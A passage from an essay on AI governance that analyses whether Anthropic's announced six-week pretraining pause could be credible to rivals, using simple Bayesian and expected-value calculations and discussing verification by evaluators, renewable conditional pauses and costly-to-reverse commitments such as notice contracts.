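To check a delay, a rival has to know what the developer would otherwise have done. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong, where a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage. Developers have to do that next stage in any case. If Anthropic would have used the chips for it in November and December anyway, it gave up nothing by calling the period a delay.

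Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead after so public a statement, somebody would report it. That is possible, but a lack of reports is weak evidence unless reports are likely. Suppose a rival starts with a 0.3 probability that a developer is honest, every deceiver secretly trains during its supposed pause, and outsiders would notice 20% of the secret runs. After six quiet weeks, the rival should believe the developer is honest with probability

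$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.35$$

If evaluators inside the company would notice 80% of the runs and were free to say so, the same silence would raise the probability to 0.68. METR already has staff there who could look for a hidden run. To show that a delay was real, they would also need a training schedule from before the decision. A developer could give its evaluators a dated schedule every few months and let them publish any changes, without revealing what the runs were for.

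Some honest strategies look like racing until their final stage. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a fallback plan in which careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use the lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this is functionally the same as openly racing for dominance. A rival would agree, because companies following either strategy speed up first and differ only in what they do once they are ahead.

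CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is really trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, and expects it to have less than a month of lead left to use. Amodei denies this and says that his "race to the top" means setting an example that competitors will copy. Anthropic's current speed doesn't show which of them is right.

### When restraint helps a less careful competitor

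If an honest developer slows down and a reckless one does not, the reckless one may take the lead. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that developers need a lead to be able to take costly precautions. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the delay, put illustrative numbers on the problem. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, and 60% if someone else gets there first. Stopping alone is then a bad bet unless it persuades others to stop. To see how persuasive it would have to be, assume that a general pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and let p be the probability that the others join. Stopping for good is better than carrying on if

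$$0.95p + 0.60(1-p) > 0.80, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 0.57$$

A pause that ends when nobody joins is much easier to justify. If six lost weeks would lower the chance only from 80% to 78%, the 0.60 becomes 0.78, and pausing is worthwhile if p is above about 0.12. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends this kind of pause, in which a company would stop frontier training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if others did not follow. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as preferring a joint pause that includes governments, and failing that, one among the companies most concerned about alignment.

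A pause that barely sets back an honest company is also easy for a deceptive one to accept. In Kydd's model of reassurance, a six-week trial before a year-long joint pause would distinguish honest companies from hostile ones only if each company thought the other had a 5% to 6% chance of being honest.

Renewing the pause could make a deceiver give up more. A company might stop for six weeks and renew only if its main competitor had matched it. Four matched periods add up to 24 weeks, within the 21 to 35 weeks that would separate honest companies from deceivers at a trust of 20%. The honest company never risks much more than six weeks at a time, while a deceiver waiting for the larger prize has to pause for all four periods. This works only if each side can tell, before renewing, whether the other really stopped.

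The condition for resuming is also hard to apply. Irving concedes that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which they rarely do. He sees it as an advantage that a company can define the pause to suit its own teams. This makes pausing easier, but it also lets a deceptive company define the pause so that it leaves out its most valuable work. Two companies could reduce both problems by agreeing beforehand which runs count and letting an outside body decide whether either has broken the terms.

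### How hard must it be to restart?

Nixon's weapons scientists kept their knowledge, and Gorbachev could have ended his test moratorium at any time. AI developers can reverse most kinds of restraint even faster. But temporary restraint can still protect a rival if the sender needs longer to restart than the rival needs to notice and respond.

Suppose a rival would need four weeks to discover that a developer had resumed capability work and eight more to restart its own paused programme. Postponing a training run that could begin tomorrow, or transferring staff who could return next week, would not protect the rival. A developer that leased most of its chips to hospitals and universities for a year, under non-cancellable contracts, would be much slower to restart, provided it could not rent replacements elsewhere. Capping compute or switching chips off protects the rival only if reversing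 the step takes longer than those 12 weeks.

Some steps that seem irreversible are less useful as signals than they look. A developer can delete a model's weights in front of witnesses, but it can't prove that no copy exists. It can also publish its best training methods, which can't be undone and would wipe out much of a deceiver's lead. But publication would also give the methods to every careless developer, so an honest developer might reasonably refuse.

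The alternative is to give someone else control over the decision to restart. A developer could sign a contract that requires 12 weeks' public notice before it resumes, with a substantial penalty for breach and evaluators who can see whether it has started early. If the same contract bound its competitors, an honest developer would give up little except the ability to restart without warning them. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would work similarly between American companies, since none of them could shorten it alone. It would reassure Beijing much less, because the American government could change the law or exempt one of its own projects.
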